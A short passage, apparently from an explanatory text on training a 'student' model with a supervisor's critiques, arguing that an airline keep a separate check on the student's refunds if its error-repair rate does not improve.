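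Where the student improves also matters. If the critiques reduce hasty first drafts but leave the repair rate unchanged, the student has learned what the supervisor knew about fares but not how to find mistakes, so the airline should keep a separate check on the student's refunds.
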